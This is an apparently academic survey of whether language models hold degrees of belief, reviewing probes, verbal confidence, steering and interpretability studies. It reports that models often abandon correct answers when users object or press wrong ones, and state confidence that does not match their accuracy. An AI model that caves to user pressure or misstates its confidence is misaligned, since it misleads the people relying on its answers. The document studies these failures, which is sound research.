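Both the credence view and the matching view assume that a model has one degree of belief in each claim. If it has none, an honesty direction of either kind has nothing to track, and if it has several, researchers have to decide which one to use. Suppose a model says it is 95% sure that Australia's capital is Canberra but turns down a bet that anyone more than 70% sure should take. Its firm answer, "It's Canberra", matches the credence it reports but overstates the credence its betting implies by at least 25 percentage points. The truth view avoids this problem because a claim's truth doesn't depend on what the model believes.

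Doubts about a model's credence can amount to three different claims:

- The model has no credences. Its answers depend on the wording of each prompt, and no degree of belief lies behind them.
- It has several credences in the same claim and they conflict, for instance one that governs its assertions and another that governs its bets.
- It has one credence, but current methods measure it badly.

If two measures of confidence disagree, any of these claims could explain it.

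### The case that credences may not exist

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they say that a model is 70% sure of something, so these statements are false if models have no credences. They reject two other readings. The first is that the statements are shorthand for token probabilities. Token probabilities undoubtedly exist, but they concern only which token comes next, while researchers attribute credences in all sorts of claims, such as who directed a film. The second is that researchers mean a number that engineers extract because it is useful, whether or not it reflects a belief. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers want to build honest models and worry that a model could merely imitate a well-calibrated person, which makes sense only if the model's real confidence can differ from the number it produces.

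Taken literally, a credence is a mental state that combines with desires to cause behaviour. Many economists instead define a person's credences as whatever numbers make sense of her choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers on language models can't have this definition in mind, since they cite self-reports and answer frequencies rather than patterns of choice as evidence.

The most promising argument for credences is that they would explain what models can do. A model can move through a simulated environment with text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might also do this using statistical patterns in language. Truth probes show that activations contain information about truth values, which isn't enough for belief. If a model had desires about claims that happened to be stronger for true ones, a probe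 could predict truth from the desires. Even a belief-like state might sort claims into true and false without representing degrees of confidence. The model's own reports can't show whether it has credences, because training on human text would teach it to talk like someone with credences either way.

Keeling and Street think that even if models have credences, most statements about those credences could be false because the measurements are unreliable. A model samples its stated confidence from its token probabilities, so it may report 95% once and 80% the next time. Sampling settings can also distort estimates based on how often repeated answers agree. One common setting keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a threshold. If Canberra has a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 leaves only Canberra, so the model gives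 the same answer every time and its apparent credence rises from 0.7 to 1.

Some critics go further and argue that a system that only predicts words can't have beliefs. Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model's mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that such critics confuse a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about which firms will do well. Similarly, a network may predict text better if it tracks what is true. They don't claim that it must track truth, since forming beliefs isn't useful in some environments. They consider whether models have beliefs to be largely an empirical question.

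### What a probe may read instead of belief

However, the methods did poorly in Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments. Probes they trained on LLaMA 30B using Azaria and Mitchell's method did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only between 53% and 60%. Marks and Tegmark later did much better with negations in the training data, so probes need not fail in this way.

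Training a probe with supervision requires statements that people can label with certainty, which excludes claims such as "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". On the remaining statements, a probe can score well by tracking something that coincides with truth, such as whether a statement is both true and socially acceptable to assert.

Burns and colleagues' method avoids labels by using pairs of opposite statements. A probe gives a score p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation, and training minimizes

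loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two scores sum to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But the second also prevents the probe from giving scores that match moderate credences. If the model's credence in a claim is 0.6, the faithful scores 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001. The method could therefore find yes-or-no beliefs at best.

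Levinstein and Herrmann's probes of LLaMA 30B reached losses of 0.013 or less, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. Statements without "not" got an average score of 0.97 or 0.99, depending on the layer, and statements with it got 0.04 or 0.01. The scores for a statement and its negation therefore sum to about 1, but they carry no information about what the model believes.

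Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between a useful probe and a belief with a forecaster who relies on her uncle's share tips. He is always wrong, so she predicts the opposite of what he says. Her forecasts depend entirely on his opinions and are very accurate, but they aren't his opinions. He buys shares on his own forecasts and never uses hers. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into accurate probabilities that play no part in the model's behaviour. This is why one of the conditions the two philosophers later proposed for a belief representation is that the model uses it.

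This supports the claim that researchers measure models' beliefs badly, but it leaves open whether models have any beliefs to measure.

### A preregistered audit of three signals

Ghosh and colleagues fixed their main hypotheses and pass marks before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. They gave five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, 500 questions from each of six sets, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. For each question they compared verbal confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a linear probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered.

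If verbal confidence reflects one stable quantity, different ways of asking for it should rank the answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, but no pair reached it. The correlations ranged from −0.069, between the number and the option to pass, to 0.247, between the five labels and the option to pass.

The option to pass also reveals a direct inconsistency. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one cost two, and a pass earned nothing. For a model with credence p in its answer, answering is worth

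p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

This is positive whenever p is above two-thirds, so a model that is at least 90% sure should answer. The models often passed even when they stated a confidence of 90 or more, which is inconsistent.

Verbal confidence was also nearly unrelated to the probe's output, with a rank correlation of 0.086 over all the test questions. After Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated both signals separately for each combination of model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83. The higher correlation mostly reflects differences in difficulty between the question sets. If a model gets 80% of one set right and 10% of another, recalibration puts both signals near 0.8 on the first set and near 0.1 on the second. The signals then correlate strongly across the two sets combined, even if they are unrelated within each set.

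The probes and sample agreement correlated moderately in most combinations. Some of this correlation comes from the design, because the probes' training labels recorded whether the sampled answers to a question varied more than usual in meaning. This weakens the correlation as evidence that both track the same credence. On the 842 questions with all three signals, resolution was 0.032 for verbal confidence, 0.052 for the probe and 0.064 for sample agreement.

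The probes may also have picked up features of the questions. Ghosh and colleagues trained a second classifier on weighted word counts from the question alone. They compared it with each probe at its onset, the first depth where the probe's AUROC reached 0.65 and stayed at least that high at the next depth. The word-count classifier did at least as well as the probe in 9 of 11 factual-recall combinations. On PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, its AUROC was 0.79 for the 7B chat model, compared with 0.70 for the probe. A classifier can learn which words signal a difficult topic without any access to the model's confidence.

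At their best layers, the probes beat the word counts in all 11 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the audit dropped any combination where no layer beat the word counts, and choosing the best of 21 layers favours the probes. Still, the later layers probably contain something beyond the words of the question.

### What a user's reply changes

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studies how a model's confidence changes during a conversation. The model answers a trivia question and the user replies. Tran separately varies whether the user asks again, agrees or objects, and whether the user supplies an answer, which may be right or wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions, of which it first got 119 right and 81 wrong.

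| User's reply | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Gives the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

An objection alone made the model abandon many correct answers but rarely led it to a correct one. It moved to the right answer mainly when the user supplied it. (Most of the 15 losses after an objection with the right answer are scoring errors.)

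Tran measured four signals before and after the reply: verbal confidence, the text likelihood of the answer averaged over its tokens, P(True), and the score of a linear probe. Tran trained the probe to predict whether the model's first answers were correct and then froze it, so any later change in its score comes from a change in the activations. The next table shows the average changes.

| User's reply | Verbal confidence | Text likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
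|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

In one model family, verbal confidence fell after all four kinds of reply, so Tran attributes the fall to the length of the conversation. No other family showed the same fall, and in Phi-4 verbal confidence rose after all four. Text likelihood tended to rise because a model repeats itself fluently. On average, P(True) hardly changed except when the user pressed a wrong answer, and it fell by 0.85 where the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

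The frozen probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again. It rose by 0.64 on wrong answers that became right after the user objected and gave the right answer, and it fell when the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Tran calls the score a persistence readout because it tracks the answer the model keeps. A readout of truth should have risen only when the answer became right.

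That argument counts against the view that the direction tracks truth, but not against the view that it tracks credence. A model can have high credence in a wrong answer, and its credence in a new answer can rise when a user vouches for that answer. The rise after a request to answer again is harder to explain, because the request contains no evidence about the question. This rise occurred even when the model repeated its answer word for word, so it doesn't come from comparing credences in two different answers.

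The size of the rise is partly an artefact. The probe separated its own training answers perfectly, so wrong answers began with scores near 0 and had little room to fall. Tran later retrained it in five rounds, each time scoring only questions that the probe had not seen. On Qwen2.5-7B, scores for answers that stayed wrong still rose by 0.32 both when the user asked again and when the user agreed. Llama-3-8B gave some support, with rises of 0.20 and 0.12 once Tran had removed the surplus text it produced after its answers. Four other models did not bear the result out:

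- In Mistral-7B and Phi-4, the average change was negative.
- In Qwen2-7B, it was small and could have been zero.
- In Qwen2.5-14B, it was negative when the user asked again and positive when the user agreed.

Tran also noticed the persistence pattern only after testing two preregistered hypotheses. One was that verbal confidence would rise under misleading persuasion, but it fell. The other was that the probe would predict the correctness of the second answer better than verbal confidence does, but its advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The studies Tran later preregistered covered only how users can get a model to correct its errors.

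Those errors were stable. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 answers that were still wrong when it answered a second time. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. When Tran let the model abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94% of the errors, so they may not be firm false beliefs despite their stability. But it also abstained on 62% of the questions it had twice answered correctly, so the offer itself may encourage abstention.

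Tran concludes that two signals can't both estimate one underlying confidence if they respond to different replies and disagree about the same conversation. But these differences show only that something else affects at least one of them. Two thermometers can both respond to air temperature and still disagree because one hangs in the sun.

Some of the results could be reconciled with a single credence if P(True) tracks it. When the user pressed a wrong answer, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63 for text likelihood and from 0.85 to 0.65 for the probe, but stayed at about 0.86 for P(True). Perhaps the model gave in to the user without being convinced, and P(True) continued to reflect what it believed. But the figures would also fit a model with one credence that guides its answers and another that guides its judgements about them.

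### Whether poor agreement reflects poor instruments

Low correlations between formats don't by themselves show that there is no credence. Noise weakens the correlation between two measures even if both respond to the same thing. If r is the correlation they would have without noise, and R₁ and R₂ are the shares of their variance that don't come from noise, then

observed correlation = r × √(R₁ × R₂)

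Suppose two formats measure the same credence, so r is 1, but only a quarter of the variance in each comes from that credence. The observed correlation would then be 0.25, about what Ghosh and colleagues found between the labels and the option to pass. Noise can't explain the correlation of −0.069 (95% interval −0.111 to −0.030), because noise pulls a positive correlation towards zero but not below it. The format must have affected those answers in some other way. The numerical format was also insensitive, since most replies were 90 or higher.

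People's reports of their beliefs also vary with the question, and we don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that economists disagree about how to interpret such variation. The wording of a question can be evidence, so a person who answers differently may have changed her mind for a good reason. We can also compare what people say with what they do. Someone who keeps buying shares presumably expects them to rise, whatever she says, but a language model's behaviour in these studies consists entirely of text. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test people on their three formats, so their results can't show whether the models were less consistent than a person would be.

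In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) concluded that the models of that time could not give coherent probabilities for claims with indeterminate truth values. More recent evidence is more favourable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number can explain a model's responses to many different prompts. They used 500 cases on each of three topics: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game with hidden roles is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average. They asked for 16 responses per case, including stated probabilities, plain decisions and bets.

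They assume that a degree of belief z lies behind all the responses to a case. The probability that the model takes an action, such as testing the patient, is then given by

logit Pr(action | z) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The constants α and β can differ from prompt to prompt. If β is 3 and α is 2.08, the model is equally likely to act or not when z is one-third, acts 96% of the time when z is 0.6, and acts 11% of the time when z is 0.2. Smolin and Wilder need a restriction of this kind on how z relates to the model's responses, because without one a single number could encode any pattern of responses.

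Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, z, from the stated probabilities alone and used it to predict the decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the stated probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons and explained 60% to 90% of their variance. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions, which counts against the idea that these models have two conflicting credences. The predictions also remained accurate for kinds of decision and subjects that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula.

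Less capable models were much harder to predict. In some of them, the responses seemed to depend on a shared number but to use inconsistent scales. Such a model might call an event 60% likely and still refuse a bet worth taking at any probability above 33%. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of z, especially in the most capable models, so the poor results for verbal confidence in small Qwen models may be weak evidence about larger ones.

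These results show that the models have credences only in the economists' thin sense. Smolin and Wilder start from the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational predicts its actions well enough. Keeling and Street require a state that causes the behaviour, and predicting the behaviour doesn't show that such a state exists. Each prompt also described the whole case, so a simple feature such as the patient's age could have influenced all the responses in the same direction. An honesty direction needs a representation in the activations, but Smolin and Wilder looked only at outputs.

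They also found that a model's degree of belief can change considerably while it reasons. They let a model begin reasoning, split the reasoning into separate continuations, and compared the beliefs expressed in each. A credence may therefore belong to one run of the model at one point in its reasoning, so two measurements can disagree because the credence changed between them.

### What would favour each claim

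The three claims differ in what they predict when researchers go beyond correlating existing measures.

| Claim | Predicting new responses | Reducing noise in the measures | Changing a candidate representation of credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credence | Some responses give little help in predicting others | Agreement stays low | Responses change without a common pattern |
| Several conflicting credences | Two or more numbers predict better than one | Agreement rises within groups of measures but not between them | Only one group of responses changes |
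| One badly measured credence | One number predicts nearly all responses | Agreement rises between all the measures | Answers, bets and reports change together |

On the first of these tests, the most capable models behave as if they had one credence in each case. For the small models that Ghosh and colleagues studied, and for short factual answers like those Tran used, the evidence still fits all three claims. Asking many times in each format and averaging the replies would help distinguish them, because averaging removes random noise but not a real conflict between formats. Changing the activations would be more informative. Tran didn't do this, so it is unknown whether the persistence readout affects the model's answers.

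Levinstein and Herrmann suggest an experiment in which researchers know what the credence ought to be. The researchers tell the model that a ball is drawn at random from an urn containing six yellow balls and four purple ones, so the correct credence in purple is 0.4. If they vary the mixture and every signal rises with the share of purple balls, the signals differ mainly in scale. If bets follow the mixture but verbal confidence doesn't, the model has the information and fails to report it. Good results would still not settle whether the model has a single credence about ordinary facts, because it can work out the chance of a purple ball by arithmetic without having any degree of belief about who directed a film.

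## Whether inner confidence and stated confidence are separate signals in the network

When a model says it is 95% sure of answers that it gets right only 60% of the time, the network may be computing a single estimate of how likely each answer is to be right and expressing it badly, or the stated confidence may come from a separate computation that ignores the estimate. In the second case, steering along a direction could make the model sound less sure, and so seem more honest, without changing anything like a belief. Stated confidence would disagree with other measures in either case, so researchers have examined the activations to tell the two apart.

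Two papers reach conclusions that seem to conflict. Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, conclude that stated confidence and accuracy lie along unrelated directions. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, conclude that stated confidence comes from the model's own evaluation of its answer.

### A direction for hedging

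Ji and colleagues studied wording rather than numbers. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions: TriviaQA (quiz questions), Natural Questions and PopQA. They found their direction in three steps:

1. Ask the model to answer in one sentence and to hedge if it is unsure, and sample several answers to each question.
2. Have a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate how doubtful each answer sounds, from 0 to 1, and average the ratings. An answer that avoids the question counts as fully doubtful.
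3. Take the questions with the highest and lowest averages, record the activations at the last token of each question, and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

From the middle layers onwards, the two groups separate clearly and the three datasets give very similar directions. Adding the direction while the model runs makes its answers express more doubt, and subtracting it makes them express less. To check that the judge wasn't picking up some other property of the text, Ji and colleagues built a second direction from how closely the answers resembled stock phrases such as "Not a clue". This second direction had the same effect.

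The activations come from before the model writes anything, so the direction separates questions that will get doubtful answers from questions that will get firm ones. The two groups of questions probably differ in other ways too, such as obscurity. The direction may also track refusal as much as hedging, because the models rarely express doubt without refusing in their ordinary output. Ji and colleagues derived the direction they used to correct the models from questions with doubt ratings of at least 0.9 or at most 0.05. Few answers containing "probably" would fall in either group.

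They then compared how doubtful the answers sounded with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. The table shows the correlations.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
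| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The correlation of 0.05 understates how closely wording and inner uncertainty are related, because consistent refusals sound very doubtful but have a semantic entropy of zero, which Ji and colleagues call an artefact of the measure. They found such refusals on 31% of PopQA questions, compared with 1.4% on TriviaQA. If doubt and entropy matched perfectly on 70 questions, with both at 0 for half and both at 1 for the other half, adding 30 consistent refusals (doubt 1, entropy 0) would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.54.

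Refusals can't explain everything, since the correlation on Natural Questions is only 0.38 and consistent refusals are rare there. But all these figures compare two properties of the output, so they don't show whether the network represents the two separately.

### What steering the wording changes

Ji and colleagues used the direction to make the wording match semantic entropy. When a detector flagged an answer as a likely error, they added the direction with strength

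α(x) = semantic entropy(x) − verbal uncertainty(x)

with the entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They set negative values to zero and capped large ones, so the steering could make answers more doubtful but never firmer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the three datasets.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 3.4% |
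| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% |

Confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, while hedged errors rose by only 3.4 points and refusals by 8.8. Some of the new refusals replaced correct answers. The model's knowledge did not increase, and most of the improvement came from answering less often.

Some of the reduction also did not depend on the hedging direction. When Ji and colleagues pushed the activations in random directions with the same strength, confident errors fell to 28.0% on average, a drop more than two-fifths as large as the full effect. But random pushes hardly changed how doubtful the wrong answers sounded (from 0.49 to 0.50), while the hedging direction raised this to 0.61. So the hedging direction does control wording, but counting only confident errors exaggerates its effect.

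The correlation between wording and semantic entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.55, which was the aim of the method. But the researchers computed the entropy outside the model, from repeated answers, and used it to set the strength, so the result doesn't show that the network could make the connection itself.

Ji and colleagues also found that wording and semantic entropy together predict errors better than entropy alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76. Part of this gain may come from recognising refusals, which they counted as non-errors, so the result doesn't establish that wording contains information about accuracy that entropy misses.

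### Separate probes for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar compared directions inside the network. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, general knowledge and trivia, with three kinds of prompt:

- The correctness prompt asks the model to solve a problem and doesn't mention confidence.
- The confidence prompt asks it to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it is that it can solve the problem, without solving it.
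- The joint prompt asks for the rating and then the solution.

They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt and fitted linear probes by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The accuracy probe predicts how often the model solves a problem in 50 attempts. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (before training as a chat assistant), the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual success rate after they sorted the questions into bins. So before the model begins an answer, its activations contain a lot of information about whether it will succeed.

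A second probe predicted the stated number from activations under the confidence prompt, and explained 85% of its variance on new questions. Miao and Ungar then compared the weights of the two probes by their cosine:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but does not use it.

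Miao and Ungar got a different answer when they found the directions another way. They subtracted the average activation of low-confidence questions from that of high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 under the confidence prompt but fell as low as −0.63 under the joint prompt. Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from solving the problem, which they call the reasoning contamination effect.

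The timing doesn't fit this explanation. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any steps. The model may have begun some of the work internally, but the reversal can't depend on written reasoning. The prompts also end differently, since the confidence prompt stops at "Confidence:", where the next token should be a number, while the joint prompt goes on to describe the format of the solution.

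A negative cosine between differences in means can also arise without any opposition between confidence and accuracy in the network. If the model is more confident on long problems but solves fewer of them, both differences will include problem length, with opposite signs. The −0.63 may therefore reflect which problems the model was overconfident about, a pattern in its behaviour that the researchers could have seen from the ratings.

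### Why a small cosine is weak evidence of independence

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that 99.9% of cosines between random vectors with about 8,000 dimensions fall within ±0.036. This range is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so its range is about ±0.055, and a cosine below 0.04 is within what we would expect from two random directions.

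We would expect this near-zero cosine if the network represented confidence and accuracy separately. But two probes that measure nearly the same thing can also have a cosine near zero if their weights differ in dimensions that hardly affect their scores. In the following example, each activation has three numbers that vary independently.

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across questions | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
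| Weights of probe A | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights of probe B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine between the weights is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.01. Yet the scores correlate at 0.99, because almost all the variation in both comes from the first number. The probes rank questions almost identically, so comparing only their weights would wrongly suggest that they are unrelated.

A better measure weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, this weighted cosine is

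aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

which is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the example it is 0.99. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested both measures on truth probes from different domains, in a model whose activations have 8,192 numbers but effectively vary along fewer than 100 directions. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe from one domain worked in another. The ordinary cosine explained 56%, and in some conditions as little as 1%.

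A probe's weights also need not point along the direction in which the network represents a property. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these directions can be almost perpendicular, and that probes for different properties can point in almost the same direction. Limits on the lengths of the vectors rule this out, but we can't assume that a trained model stays within those limits. So even if we knew the exact angle between two probes, we couldn't infer the angle between the directions that represent the properties they detect.

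Miao and Ungar recognise part of this problem, and their appendix has better evidence than the cosine. Using the same activations, they found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence, then removed one set at a time. Removing the accuracy directions left a probe for stated confidence with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the confidence directions left a probe for accuracy with 72% to 96%. When they removed a property's own directions, its probe explained no variance, so the ten directions did contain the information the probe used.

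They also looked for the combinations of directions from the two sets whose scores correlated most. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. So the two signals are weakly related in this model at the point where it is about to answer or give a rating. This claim is weaker than saying the network keeps them entirely separate, but the correlations support it much better than a cosine of 0.04 could.

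### Correcting the stated number

To change the stated number, Miao and Ungar needed a steering direction as well as a probe. They gave the model each question with 11 different instructions about confidence. One instruction said to assume that most answers are wrong and to rate most problems below 20. For each question, they took the average activation of runs with ratings above 75 and subtracted the average for runs with ratings below 25. They then averaged these differences over questions to get the direction.

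Each difference compares runs on the same question, so it leaves out how hard the question is. The direction therefore captures how sure the model is about to sound, which depends mostly on its instructions, and has little to do with which questions the model can answer. Steering along the direction works well for changing stated confidence. On mathematics problems, it could lower Llama 3.1 8B's average rating from 45 to 18 or raise it to 86. Qwen2.5-7B was less responsive on trivia, where the same range of steering moved its average only between 46 and 68.

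The correction combines the dial with the accuracy probe:

1. Read the accuracy probe at the end of the correctness prompt, and convert its output into a target confidence with a curve fitted on separate questions.
2. Look up the steering strength that produces this confidence on average, and apply it while the model answers the confidence prompt.

Each question gets its own strength, so the model can become more confident about some problems and less about others. The table gives calibration error on mathematics problems, in percentage points.

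| Model | Without steering | With steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but in their figures it ranges from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold. The gains are large either way. The model solves the problems in a separate run, so the steering can't affect its answers.

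However, the steered model's good calibration comes from the probe. The probe chooses the number, and the steering makes the model state it. Printing the probe's output beside the answer would presumably work just as well.

Miao and Ungar trained the probe on the model's actual success rate, so it may have learned to detect the kinds of problem the model usually gets wrong rather than the model's internal confidence. The correction therefore doesn't show that overconfidence is a failure to report that internal confidence.

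### A signal that forms just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a model produces its stated confidence, mainly using Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The model first answered the questions. It then saw each question again with its own answer and was asked to rate the answer, without reasoning, in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

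A model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it might already have done so. The line break just after the answer allows a test, because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, and nothing before the line break mentions confidence. If the model works out its confidence only on request, changing the activations there to represent a different level of confidence should not affect the confidence it states.

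Kumaran and colleagues built a steering direction from 25 answers that the model rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. A separate model checked the answers, which were usually a few tokens long, and found no hedges such as "perhaps", so the direction can't come from doubtful wording in the answers either.

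Several kinds of intervention pointed to the line break:

- Steering there raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, where the model is about to give its rating, worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. At the token after the line break, it did nothing.
- Replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions reduced the ratings of confident answers to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break in one layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.
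- Replacing the line break's activation with one from another question moved the rating towards that question's rating. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings provided the control.

To trace the information's route, they blocked attention between particular tokens. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in the control. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, but in earlier layers. So information seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and later from the line break to the final colon.

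The partial effects suggest this is one of several routes. In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the final colon. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect there, perhaps because the information also passes through the tokens in between. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, replacing the activation at the line break with an average didn't disrupt the ratings either. Its reasoning contained the same information, especially near the end. The main result still held for other datasets, a numerical scale and Qwen2.5-7B.

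Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence reflects more than the probability of the answer's words. Six summaries of the token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained another 38%. The last token before the answer contained much less information about the rating, and steering there had no effect. They conclude that the model's evaluation of its answer goes beyond how fluently it produced the words.

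The extra 38% is variance in stated confidence, however, and may be unrelated to accuracy. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71), so whatever else goes into the ratings didn't make them a better guide to correctness than token probability.

### Hedges, refusals and numbers in one small model

The word "confidence" covers several kinds of output, and a model might produce them differently. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three of them in Qwen3-4B, using 450 short stories in which the right degree of confidence follows from logic. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil must be in the blue one. If it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in the blue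 one.

The model was tested in three formats, in which it could complete a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", reply "I don't know", or give a score from 1 to 5. When the story settled the question, the model was consistently certain, as it should be. When the story left the question open, it was wrongly certain in 14% of cases with the sentence, 27% with the option to say "I don't know", and 80% with the score. It usually failed with the score even though any number below 5 counted as uncertain.

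Mazzaccara and colleagues then split the middle layers' activity into smaller units, called features, using transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce a layer's computation with only a few features active at a time. They looked for features that were more active in the uncertain stories and also pushed the next word towards "might" or "could". Switching off the top 20 made the model say "is" or "did" in every uncertain story it had previously got right. Switching off the top 20 features for certainty had no effect on the other stories. In this model, certainty appears to be the default, and a small set of features has to override it.

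Making the 20 uncertainty features stronger corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences. At three times their normal strength, the features also changed 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers to "I don't know", but changed only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. Strengthening these features can therefore change the model's wording while almost never changing the number it states.

This doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for numerical confidence. Mazzaccara and colleagues chose the features for their effect on "might" and "could", which favours confidence expressed in sentences over numerical scores. In the overconfident cases, the model also gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95, so an intervention in the right direction could be too weak to change the score. They studied one small model without its reasoning mode, and note that using larger models or written reasoning can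 reduce overconfidence.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies asked models to express confidence about different things, at different points.

| Study | Model behind the main result | What the model expresses | Has it answered yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Three chat models, 7–8 billion parameters | Doubt in the wording of an answer | No |
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | A rating of whether it can solve a problem | No |
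| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, chat version | A rating of an answer it has given | Yes |
| Mazzaccara and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | "Might", "I don't know" or a score | No |

I think the most important difference is whether the model has an answer to evaluate. Miao and Ungar told the model not to solve the problem, so its rating could only be a forecast of its own ability. Kumaran and colleagues found a signal that forms when the model reads a finished answer, and it would have no answer to draw on in Miao and Ungar's experiment. The very poor scores from Qwen3-4B also came before any answer. In line with this, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, through most of the network, probes are better calibrated on activations from after the solution than on those from before it.

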